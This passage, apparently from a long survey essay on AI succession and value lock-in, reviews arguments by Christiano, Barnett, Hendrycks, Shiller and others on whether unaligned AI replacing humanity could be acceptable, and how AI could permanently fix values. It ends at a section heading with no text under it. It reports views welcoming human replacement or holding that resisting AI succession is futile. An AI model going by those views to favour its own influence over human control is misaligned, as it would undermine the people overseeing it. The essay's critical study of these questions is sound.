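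Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by leaving humans this share, so going as far as human extinction would gain very little. Humans might still get over 90% of what they would want from having everything, because the economy would be astronomically larger. However, they would still be replaced in the sense of losing influence. The compromise would also require digital minds that reliably respect the human share, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designing them to do so would be like engineering obedient children.

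### Whether Eigenism answers it

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, rejects the impartial starting point. On his view, an agent should weigh each being's wellbeing by how much that being shares of the agent's own pattern, meaning its memories, relationships, values and history. If *k* is this connectedness and *w* is wellbeing, the agent tries to maximise

*S* = Σ *kw*

summed over all beings. A utilitarian gives everyone the same *k*, and an egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0. Hendrycks prefers a measure that divides the credit for any piece of information among all who carry it. A memory that only your husband shares connects you to him strongly, while a language that a billion people speak connects you to each of them hardly at all.

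A government would apply the formula to its community's shared pattern. Suppose a town of *N* people, each with wellbeing *w*₁, considers adding *M* AIs, each with wellbeing *w*₂. The AIs share only generic things with the town, such as its language, which make up a fraction *g* of its pattern. They take over part of the credit for those things from the townspeople, so the total changes by about

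Δ*S* = (*M* / (*N* + *M*)) × *g* × (*w*₂ − *w*₁)

Suppose the town has 1,000 people, each with a wellbeing of 10, and *g* is 0.2. All connectedness adds up to 1, so *S* starts at 10. Adding 9,000 barely happy AIs, each with a wellbeing of 1, lowers *S* by 0.9 × 0.2 × 9, or 1.62. Adding trillions more could not raise the loss above 1.8 or turn it into a gain. Hendrycks uses this result to answer a version of Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", in which a vast number of barely happy AIs is better than a billion flourishing humans.

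The answer works for barely happy AIs, but Shiller's are happier than we are. If their wellbeing is 100, the same formula gives a gain of 16.2, for a total of 26.2. If the town then had no room for both and the humans died out, the AIs would hold all the credit for the generic part, and *S* would be 0.2 × 100 = 20. That is less than with both groups, but still twice what the humans had alone. In general, replacing everyone beats keeping the town as it was whenever

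*w*₂ / *w*₁ > 1 / *g*

Hendrycks's formula limits how much a large number of AIs can add to the case for replacement, but not how much intense happiness can. He imagines an AI that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. At a thousand times, replacement scores higher once the AIs share more than 0.1% of the town's pattern, and AIs that had learned the town's language and history might well share that much.

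Hendrycks offers an optional refinement that might help, in which benefits count for less the happier a being already is. One version uses the logarithm of wellbeing for people whom nobody could replace. If death counts as a wellbeing of 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, so no gain to others could justify killing such a person. But when he extends the formula to cover suffering, he uses the logarithm of *w* + 1, which is 0 at death, so the protection is no longer absolute. He thinks the theory probably doesn't need the refinement, but it seems to need something similar to answer Shiller.

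Eigenism also doesn't favour humans as such. Hendrycks roughly estimates that a close AI companion, if it is sentient, has a connectedness of 0.07 to its owner, while her best friend has 0.02. Connectedness fades with time, so he regards beings a million years from now as near-strangers, even if they descend from us. On his theory, we have a reason to resist a sudden replacement by unfamiliar AIs, but much less reason to care whether distant successors are human.

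### Which reasons apply to which change

The table assumes that the drift happens among ordinary humans and that the emulations are faithful at first.

| Reason | Human value drift | Replacement by emulations | Replacement by other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources serve other ends | Yes, as far as values move | Little at first, more if competition changes them | Yes, as far as AI values are from ours |
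| Successors may feel nothing | No | Probably not, though nobody can be sure | Yes, unless we learn how to tell |
| Loss of particular people and traditions | Traditions, but not people | People, if copies take the place of originals | People, and any traditions the AI doesn't continue |
| Wrongs to the living | Seldom | Yes, if the change kills, robs or overrides them | Yes, on the same condition |

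## Which successors would be acceptable

Someone who accepted every objection to replacement could still welcome a successor that was conscious, carried on the traditions we love, harmed nobody and used its resources well. In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, which act on their own wishes rather than ours, would qualify. He mostly set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether we would be happy with what such an AI did with the other stars and galaxies.

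### A threshold for good successors

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 1, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

so a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. This is a demanding standard. A future worth 0.8 would fail, even though it might be far better than anything in history.

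Scores can also fall below 0. One reader of the post pointed out that an AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to guide their behaviour. Another suggested that if valuable alien life will one day arise in the regions an AI would spread through, an AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans.

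Christiano also guessed that if unaligned AI in general flourishes on its own terms, we might recover 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and wrote that more thought could move the figure to 0% or to over 90%.

The 25% is an average, so we can't infer from it how many unaligned AIs would pass the 0.9 threshold. One in four might be worth 1 and the rest 0, or all of them might be worth 0.25, in which case none would pass. Learning to tell unaligned AIs apart would be extremely useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

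### Deserving concern and wanting good things

An AI may deserve moral concern even if we shouldn't want its preferences fulfilled. A cruel king with a toothache deserves treatment, because his pain matters as much as anyone's, but we shouldn't want his plans to succeed. Christiano worries that compassionate people will miss this distinction, and go from arguing that the welfare of AI matters to arguing that we should be happy with whatever AI chooses to do.

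Christiano cares mostly about an AI's preferences when he considers the long-run future, since they would determine what it built. When a reader suggested that its experiences might matter more, he replied that we shouldn't count on good experiences arising by luck. An AI might fill a galaxy with machines that happened to enjoy themselves, but if nobody was aiming at enjoyment, there would probably be very little of it compared with what was possible.

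Our sympathy could also mislead us, because companies will be able to design AI to attract it. Christiano imagines an AI with worthless goals that is much better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He also accepts the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy. He advises studying what particular AIs are like, and treating them compassionately while we are unsure.

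### The automated PepsiCo

Many people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they do, as we might be for our children. They would make an exception for an AI whose only goal was making paperclips, but they don't expect anyone to build one. Christiano thinks AI resembles a corporation at least as much as a child. He pictures an automated PepsiCo settling the galaxies, rather than young artists. It would be maximising profit, or something that descended from profit and no longer has any purpose.

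He regards both comparisons as crude and doesn't claim that such a future would certainly be worthless. But the example weakens Hanson's argument from upbringing. A successor could come out of human society, do useful work in it for decades, and still want nothing that we would value. Today's PepsiCo has employees, customers and shareholders who want many things besides profit, and governments can fine it. An automated version with no people in it and no government above it would lack those restraints.

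### A simulated civilisation given the keys

Christiano's best example of a good successor is a whole civilisation. Engineers would simulate the Earth, restarting until evolution produced a society of intelligent beings. When the society was slightly less mature than ours, the engineers would show it the real world and hand over control. Its members might run a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us. As software, they would be safer from ecological disasters. They would also find it easier to control any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

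These beings would follow their own values, but if they came from a process just like the one that produced us, they should be about as decent as we are. Christiano appeals to the golden rule. If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its home and receive a new one from another civilisation. He thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than each civilisation accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

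A selfish civilisation could take a new home and keep its old one, so the engineers would first test the simulated beings and release only those who would be similarly generous. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources. A civilisation deciding whether to be generous also couldn't be sure that it wasn't itself being tested in a simulation, so even its selfish members would have a reason to be generous.

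Readers found problems with the test. A civilisation generous enough to hand control to anybody is as risky as one chosen at random, so each civilisation has to check that the next one checks too. If the engineers simulated a civilisation in full, it would have less computing power than they did, and any civilisation it simulated would have less still, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller societies. To avoid this, the engineers would have to predict behaviour they hadn't seen. Christiano thought they could learn a lot from experiments on smaller groups facing the relevant decisions. The test also raises a moral problem, because beings in the discarded simulations might suffer.

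He calls the plan "completely insane", but uses it to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. One reader objected that a civilisation with values so much like ours is really aligned AI. The simulated beings aren't aligned in the sense used here, because they don't work for us or try to do what we want. But the reader was right that they are good successors because their values are close to ours. The example therefore gives little reason to think that an AI trained to do office work would be a good successor, since people disagree about how close its values would be to ours.

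### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of a bad successor is an AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. One reader thought such a successor wouldn't be that bad, because human civilisation would have left a permanent mark on the universe and the values of our biological descendants in a million years might seem just as ridiculous to us.

Another reader replied that cave dwellers might be horrified that we don't hunt or live in caves and have forgotten the creator spirits. Once they understood our lives, they would see that we had found better food and shelter and more accurate knowledge. Our descendants might pursue love and beauty in ways we can't understand, but a paperclip maximiser wouldn't pursue them at all. The first reader thought genetic engineering and emulation would alter minds far more than history has, which is close to Hanson's view of how far human values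 can change.

Christiano treated the value of a successor as a matter of degree. If a universe of paperclips scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (flourishing), preventing it would still be nearly as important as preventing extinction. Only someone who scored that universe at 0.9 or more would consider a paperclip maximiser a good successor.

### Keeping the choice open

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With aligned AI, we could keep thinking about what kind of future we want and still hand over control later, but if we handed it over first, we might never get it back.

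This argument should appeal even to people who hope for succession. Suppose that a future in which humans stay in charge permanently is worth 1, and that a new kind of AI has a 40% chance of producing a future worth 1.5 and a 60% chance of producing one worth nothing. Handing over control now has an expected value of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If humans instead kept control until they learned which future the AI would produce, and handed over only if it was the better one, the expected value would be 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

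The gain depends on people being able to find out which successors would be acceptable, and being willing to act on the answer. If attachment to our own species biases us, as Shiller believes, we might refuse a better successor forever. Whoever the aligned AI obeyed would also control the choice, and they might use it to make their own values permanent.

Aligned AI may also be too hard to build. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, an attempt at alignment with a chance *p* of ending in extinction is worth 1 − *p*. A successor worth 0.9 is the better choice once *p* exceeds 10%, while one worth 0.25 is better only once *p* exceeds 75%. For this reason, Christiano considers building a good successor a plausible backup plan. At the time, he guessed that "which AIs are good successors?" was the most valuable question in moral philosophy to work on. But the topic also scared him a little,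 because it seemed to let people hope for the best without real justification.

### Barnett's utilitarian argument

In 2024 Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that unaligned AI might be about as valuable as aligned AI to a total utilitarian. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of wellbeing, or of satisfied preferences, regardless of whose they are. An AI that gets what it wants therefore adds to the total just as a human does. If preferences are what count, Christiano's distinction mostly disappears, because it is good to satisfy the preferences of any AI that deserves concern.

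Alignment would matter to such a utilitarian if aligned AI were more likely to be conscious than unaligned AI. Barnett sees no clear reason to expect this. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may arise easily in complex minds. Even AIs that wanted only paperclips could feel satisfaction at making them, and Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is worthier than a desire for paperclips. He also expects aligned and unaligned AIs to learn from much the same human writing, which would make the unaligned ones less alien than people imagine.

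Alignment would also matter if aligned AI were more inclined than unaligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans want this. People are having fewer children, and they breed other conscious creatures mostly for food. They also like to leave nature alone, even where they could build data centres to house vast numbers of conscious AIs. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that picked up moral ideas from human writing could easily be more utilitarian than humans are.

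He concludes that the value of alignment to a total utilitarian is very uncertain, and plausibly close to zero. He still sees a point to alignment, because people who are alive now want to go on living and aligned AI would help them to. But he thinks that if AI were delayed for a long time to make it safer, many of them would die of old age before it could help. He rejects the idea that the human species deserves protection apart from the people in it.

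### Objections to Barnett

One critic, who works on AI safety, thought Barnett was wrong about where most value would come from. The critic expected nearly all of it to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, because a computer designed for that purpose could produce far more wellbeing than one that runs a factory. If 10% of people care about creating good lives and the other 90% compete for status, the 90% might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, leaving the 10% to buy most of the computing power cheaply. A small minority of altruists could then determine most of the value of a human future.

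Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether someone pursues it selfishly or for others. The critic replied that selfish people don't create many new people, and that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a tiny fraction of what the universe could support. This is a good reply if the altruistic minority exists and keeps its share of wealth. But the same reasoning applies to AIs, so the comparison depends on whether altruists are more common among humans or among AIs.

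Another critic offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks. Humanity holds a thousand of them, with equal weight, and one of these is utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI also holds a thousand outlooks, but they are drawn at random from the million. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including utilitarianism, and would then give it a weight of 1 in 1,000, so the expected weight is 1 in a million.

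The enormous gap comes from assuming a random draw, which Barnett doesn't accept. If training on human writing gave the AI a 50% chance of including utilitarianism among its values, the expected weight would be 1 in 2,000, or half the human figure. The second critic doubted that reading about utilitarianism would be enough to make an AI utilitarian. People become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and AIs may not. Barnett thinks AIs probably will feel pleasure and pain, and will at least be able to work out what others feel.

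Barnett also asked whether the critic was equally worried about the next generation of humans, whose values could also turn out differently. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it could easily disappear again. The critic agreed that it would be bad if future people saw glory only in war and enslaved their enemies, but he expected to have much more in common with future people than with unaligned AI. Hanson and Garfinkel have the same disagreement about human values rather than utilitarian ones.

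Barnett's conclusion rests mainly on how little we know about whether unaligned AI would be better or worse than humans. That is a reason to keep the choice open while we find out. The first critic also argued that if Barnett was right about how humans and AIs use resources, both would waste most of the value available. In that case, the critic said, humanity should carefully design a successor with moral views that most people would find reasonable, and willingly give it most resources.

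### The case for welcoming a successor

Shiller's proposal for artificial replacement is similar. One objection is that human weaknesses give our lives depth. He answers that engineers could include whatever weaknesses make a life better, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He replies that our bodies weren't built for easy repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland and space. He says stepping aside would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't say that anyone who has a child does wrong.

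His argument works only if we can give artificial minds the traits we choose. Reliably making a mind loyal, wise and caring is at least as hard as alignment. So the argument supports handing the world to a successor we designed with great care, but not to whatever AI companies happen to build first.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, puts less weight on choosing a successor. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he says that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it, though AI may "displace us from existence". If he is right, trying to stop it would be a waste of effort, but some successors could still be better than others, and we could still care which one replaces us.

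Faggella, a market researcher who works on AI, wants humanity to choose its "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes this as an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People who share this hope often see AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and think it could become morally better than we are. At its best, this view is unselfish. If better beings than humans are possible, it would be strange to insist that the universe should belong to us forever just because we got here first.

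Hanson thinks a successor has to be adaptive, able to survive and spread as conditions change. The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, a summary of his interview with Faggella, connects this requirement with his warnings about cultural drift. He expects a more adaptive successor to replace our world order unless we radically change course.

A successor that can't last does limited good. If it would create a future worth 1 but has a 60% chance of losing out early to something worthless, its expected value is only about 0.4. But adaptiveness only helps a successor keep control of the universe, and Christiano's question is what the successor would do with that control. An automated PepsiCo could be extremely adaptive and still do little of value.

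### What the critics say

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, says that what Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and should be a crime. He would outlaw efforts to build AI that could overpower us and that had its own self-interest by design. A careful believer in worthy successors could support that law for now, because nobody yet knows how to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

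Another difficulty is that a handover would rarely have everyone's consent. Even Shiller's version, which avoids force, might never finish, because people who rejected the plan would keep having children.

Believers in succession sometimes answer that it would be wrong to keep control of beings better than ourselves. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that controlling yourself is usually good, while controlling others, as in slavery, is not. This is a serious reason not to build such beings and make them serve us, but a much weaker reason to give them everything. Chin and colleagues suggest that people could keep control of the things they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling AI. Free AIs and free humans might then live under shared laws, much as Hanson hopes.

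Another criticism, made in one essay, is that the idea of succession spreads because it comforts people who build AI. They know the arguments that AI could end humanity, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. If they believe AI is our rightful heir, the conflict disappears. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about succession. As one reader of the essay pointed out, fear of AI could spread for equally bad reasons, such as the thrill of knowing a terrible secret.

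### How many people want a successor

Support for succession seems to be rare outside a small part of the technology world. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls some technology figures "cheerful apocalyptics". The essay suggests that such people exist but gives little idea of how many there are.

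In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the newsletter version of the Vox article.

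Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public directly about succession, but they have asked about related matters. In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people were more willing to let AI assist with some important decisions than to let it make them, even though 68% now use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024.

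People may not worry about human extinction from AI even if they don't want it, because they think it is far off or that they can't do anything about it. Polls that find little concern can therefore make succession look more popular than it is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

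In a poll for the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, 41% of young American adults favoured giving AI systems a role in government policymaking, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*. The institute's spokesman blamed disillusionment with existing institutions. People who want AI to fix a bad government presumably want it to govern on their behalf rather than replace them.

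*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 254 AI researchers, and about 67% accepted one of the ideas behind succession, that AI capable of suffering could exist at some point. By Christiano's distinction, someone can believe this and still not want AI to get what it wants. The researchers also gave intelligence less weight than the public did in judging whether a being deserves moral consideration. Most of the researchers would therefore not think that being smarter than humans gives AI much of a special moral claim.

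In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, rather than in their values. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superhuman AI forever, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If many of the guests had wanted AI to replace us, more of the disagreement should have been about values. But podcast guests are not a random sample, and they left over 40% of their value judgements unspoken, so the models had to infer them.

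## How AI could fix values in place, and what that would cost

AI could speed up value drift, but it could also end the drift by causing lock-in, a state in which the values that guide the future are very hard to change. If AI systems with values of their own held most influence when lock-in occurred, humans might never regain it.

### Why fortunes don't last, and why they might

In a 2014 essay on machine intelligence and capital accumulation, Christiano described a simple route to lock-in. He was trying to predict what is likely to happen, leaving aside what should. Who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today, and he thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this.

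In his model, tomorrow's resources come from today's, and whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, the world would grow richer but each person's share would stay the same. If some people spend part of what they have, their share shrinks until patient investors own nearly everything. If patient investors start with 1% of the world's resources and grow them by 4% a year while everyone else's grow by 2%, the investors will own half of everything after about 237 years. Once they own nearly all of it, shares stop changing, and anyone with 1% can keep it as long as they stay patient.

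Nothing like this has happened, because the most important resource is people, and nobody can control the next generation. Christiano gives four reasons why the model fails today, then argues that each would reverse in a world where cheap machine intelligence has pushed wages below what a person needs to live on.

Values change as they pass from one human generation to the next. If 1% of people share some value today, the proportion among their grandchildren could be almost anything. But owners, or earlier machines, will probably be able to set the values of new machines directly. Someone whose values guide 1% of the world's machines could then make sure they guide 1% of the next generation. Much human value drift seems to come from new people arriving, so setting values directly would remove one of its main causes.

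Wages also shrink a rich person's share of the world's capital. Someone who owns 1% of that capital earns about 0.3% of world product, because most of it goes to workers. If everyone saves the same fraction of their income, her capital grows 30% as fast as the world's. When the world's capital has doubled ten times, hers has doubled only three times, and her share has fallen from 1% to less than 0.01%. If machines did all the work, her 1% of capital would include 1% of the machines, so she would earn 1% of world product and keep her share.

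Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Christiano expects that machines that argue as persuasively as people, and seem as sympathetic, could win political representation in at least some states. If 1% of these machines shared the values of a fortune's owner, he sees no particular reason why politics would reduce the influence of those values.

Finally, owners die, and their managers and heirs never want exactly what the owners wanted, as with the founder of the children's charity. An owner could instead design a machine manager that shared her values exactly. Once technology had stopped changing much, that manager or its copies could run her affairs indefinitely.

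Christiano also considers luck, since owners never capture everything their property produces. If the world grows by 2% a year but accidents destroy 1% of everything, net growth is 1% and each owner's share stays the same. If one owner's loss is someone else's windfall, an investor can own machines that search for windfalls. A person with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of those machines.

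The argument about wages follows almost directly from machines doing all the work. The other arguments are less certain. Owners can pass on their values only if alignment succeeds, and if it fails, they could lose their share to their own machines. Political representation for machines might also increase redistribution. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever* that AIs with very little wealth might themselves want taxes and transfers.

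Christiano warns that influence could shift a great deal during the transition, "perhaps in large part to machines with alien values", and then stop shifting. This could happen without any disaster or sudden coup. If such machines owned 60% of the world's resources when the shares settled, they could keep that 60% permanently. Some people would accept this out of respect for the machines' freedom. Christiano replies that this tolerance is one of our values, and that we shouldn't assume machines will share it. He calls the whole argument plausible but far from certain.

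### Whether an institution could keep its values for a million years

In Christiano's model, many values coexist, each with a stable share. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever mental work humans can, would make it technically feasible for a single institution to impose one set of values for an extremely long time. An institution with enough power to defend itself could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

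To keep its values fixed, an institution would first have to remember what they were. Computers can store information in many places and use good copies to repair damaged ones. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its founding values, each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Over a billion years, the risk is about one in a hundred billion. The risk would be much higher if a single fault could affect every copy at once.

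Somebody still has to apply a record to cases its writers never imagined, so the institution could also store whole minds and restart them for advice. The charity, for instance, could wake an emulation of its founder and ask whether research into crops counts as feeding children. It could start from the same saved file every time, so her values would never drift. It could also compare its AI officials with earlier versions of themselves and restore any that had changed. Human institutions drift partly because their staff die, forget and want other things, and AI staff need not do any of these.

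One reader of the report doubted that such an institution could trust its own reasoning. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds what looks like a way to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument for the design is wrong, but it convinces all the civilisation's AIs because they share the same flaw in reasoning. The civilisation then fills space with something its founders didn't intend, even though every copy of its founding values is intact. It could forbid any reasoning that might lead to such errors, but then it would have to stop doing philosophy.

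The philosopher William MacAskill has since argued that many things short of a single all-powerful institution could have very long-lasting effects. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarizes his 2025 paper, he lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. He thinks several of these are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident. Settling space could have lasting effects because defenders of a star system might always have the advantage over attackers, which would let whoever claimed a system first hold it indefinitely. Even if owners later traded some systems, the result would depend heavily on who started with what.

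*Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning our uncertainty about how good it will be, will fall by about a third this century. It is as if three equally important coin tosses would decide how good the future is, and one of them will take place before 2100. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. If he is right, people who prevented an AI takeover could still lock in a bad future themselves.

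Lock-in might also begin with temporary entrenchment. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For example, a world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means to stay secure for fifty, and then use those fifty years to secure a thousand. It would not need to know at the start how to last a million years.

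### Reasons to doubt that lock-in will happen

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. Software never ages, but it still "rots", becoming harder to maintain as the programs it has to work with change. A bank's loan program might survive for a century and by then do something quite different from what the bank first wanted.

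Immortality doesn't end competition either. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. To lock in its values by takeover, a power would have to keep them stable and also defeat everybody else. Hanson thinks MacAskill describes only one process that could plausibly do this, in which a single AI improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Hanson doubts this will happen. Even a power that kept control of Earth would probably meet competition from aliens in about a billion years.

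The point about software is weaker than the point about competition. Banks change their software because customers, laws and rival banks change. An institution with no rivals could leave its programs unchanged and check them against the originals far more carefully than any bank does. So whether values stay fixed depends largely on whether competition continues.

*AGI and Lock-in* supposes an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all make it harder for anyone to build one. Even if AI could enforce a bargain that gave each group some of what it wanted, they don't see why people with different values would agree to give up their power permanently, since contracts and laws already let people make promises without binding themselves forever.

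They also doubt that early owners would keep their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who holds out for too high a price gives others a reason to invent a substitute. But this evidence comes from an economy in which people did the work, wages took most of the income and founders died, and Christiano expects all three conditions to end. Trade also doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's wealth, since an owner who sells a star system gets something in return and can use it to pursue the same values.

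Competition could also lock values in without anyone choosing them. Hanson suggests that in a stable universe, it might eventually select whichever values spread best, and those would remain the most common. Three things could prevent this: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for communities to safely ignore their rivals. Each would give people more choice over the future, but could also protect values so well that nobody else could dislodge them.

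Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own coverage of the stability claim "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied more of the technical argument, showing fairly convincingly that a dominant power could keep its values for a very long time. It says much less about whether such a power will arise.

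### What different remedies would protect

People have proposed remedies for both replacement and drift, but few of the remedies address both.

| Remedy | Effect on replacement by other AI | Effect on human value drift | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stops AI from pursuing its own aims | None by itself | Owners could make their own values permanent |
| Limits on what people delegate to AI | Keeps some influence with humans | None | Rivals without limits may win |
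| Slower AI development | Delays it | Slows only the drift that AI would add | Needs an agreed purpose and end |
| Institutions for reflection | Helps if humans keep control meanwhile | Can turn drift into change that people endorse | May have to hold back growth |
| Global control of value change | Prevents it, if the controllers stay human | Prevents it | Mistakes and tyranny could last |

Alignment deals with the danger that AI will act on its own values, but it doesn't affect how the values of the people it serves change. One participant in an online discussion of Hanson's views described value drift as a misalignment between future and present society, which AI merely brings about sooner. In Christiano's model, alignment could also cause lock-in, because it lets owners pass on their values intact. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that humans are not safe enough to build or oversee powerful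 AI, or to be the people it is aligned with. A perfectly obedient AI would greatly increase the effects of a foolish owner's mistakes.

Limits on delegation are meant to curb the replacement of humans. A state could reserve certain jobs for humans, and it could also limit AI's political power. Goldstein and Salib favor some role for AIs in democracy, but warn that people could cheaply produce AI voters with whatever opinions they liked, so that whoever bought the most computing power would win. They suggest excluding AIs that simply serve particular humans, limiting how fast AIs can reproduce, or capping AIs' combined share of the vote. Suppose 100 million humans and a billion AIs can vote, and the AIs' share is capped at 20%. The humans' 100 million votes then make up 80% of the total, so the AIs together get the equivalent of 25 million votes, and each AI's vote counts for a fortieth of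 a human's.

Such laws are useful only if the state still listens to people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that a government living off AI taxes would. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil states, because the theory behind it concerns foreign revenue that only a few citizens help to collect. If many citizens owned AIs, the state would depend on them for taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production as workers threaten to strike. If one company owned all the AI, voters would have a strong reason to tax it heavily and share out the proceeds. Redistribution would also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers. This is a good answer as long as owners can switch off their AIs and elections still decide who governs. Values would continue to drift even then, and voters with new values could use the same laws for ends we would hate.

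Slower development gives people time to work on alignment and to write these laws. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* discusses both slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and making explicitly temporary commitments. Slower development would reduce any value drift that AI speeds up, but new generations of humans would still replace old ones at the usual pace. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that a pause needs a purpose and a way to know when to end it. People could use the time to build emulations first, though this has the drawbacks already described.

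### Time to reflect

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. This remedy would let values change, but through reflection rather than drift. Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* reproduces a list of suggested lengths for this period, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years.

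A reflection that long would probably have to prevent other changes. Goldstein and Salib note that at 3% annual growth, the economy would be more than 360 times its present size after 200 years. A society could spend those 200 years preparing for such a transformation only if it kept the transformation from happening in the meantime. They suspect this would require banning space settlement and AI development. If the proposal only asks people to keep debating what is good, they say, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

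Stopping growth to allow time for reflection could also make that reflection worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restrictions on physical progress could weaken both people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. A comment on the essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* gives one reason, arguing that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up economically. Without such pressure, societies might slip back or drift at random in how they reason, so a pause meant to reduce drift could increase it.

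AI might shorten the process by doing millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour, but its conclusions might strike most people as absurd. Forcing people to obey would give the AI the influence they had hoped to keep. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could persuade many people by argument alone. That seems too pessimistic if the arguments are good and people can check them in stages. But a persuasive AI could also convince people of something false, so its success wouldn't prove that they had reflected well.

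MacAskill's idea of escape velocity is more modest: short periods of reflection lead to longer ones. A ten-year agreement not to launch probes to other stars, for example, could give its members time to negotiate a better agreement for the next fifty years. This is easier to start than a million-year pause, and easier to abandon if it goes badly. But the same process could make a tyranny permanent, so people would need a way to refuse each extension.

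### The price of controlling value change

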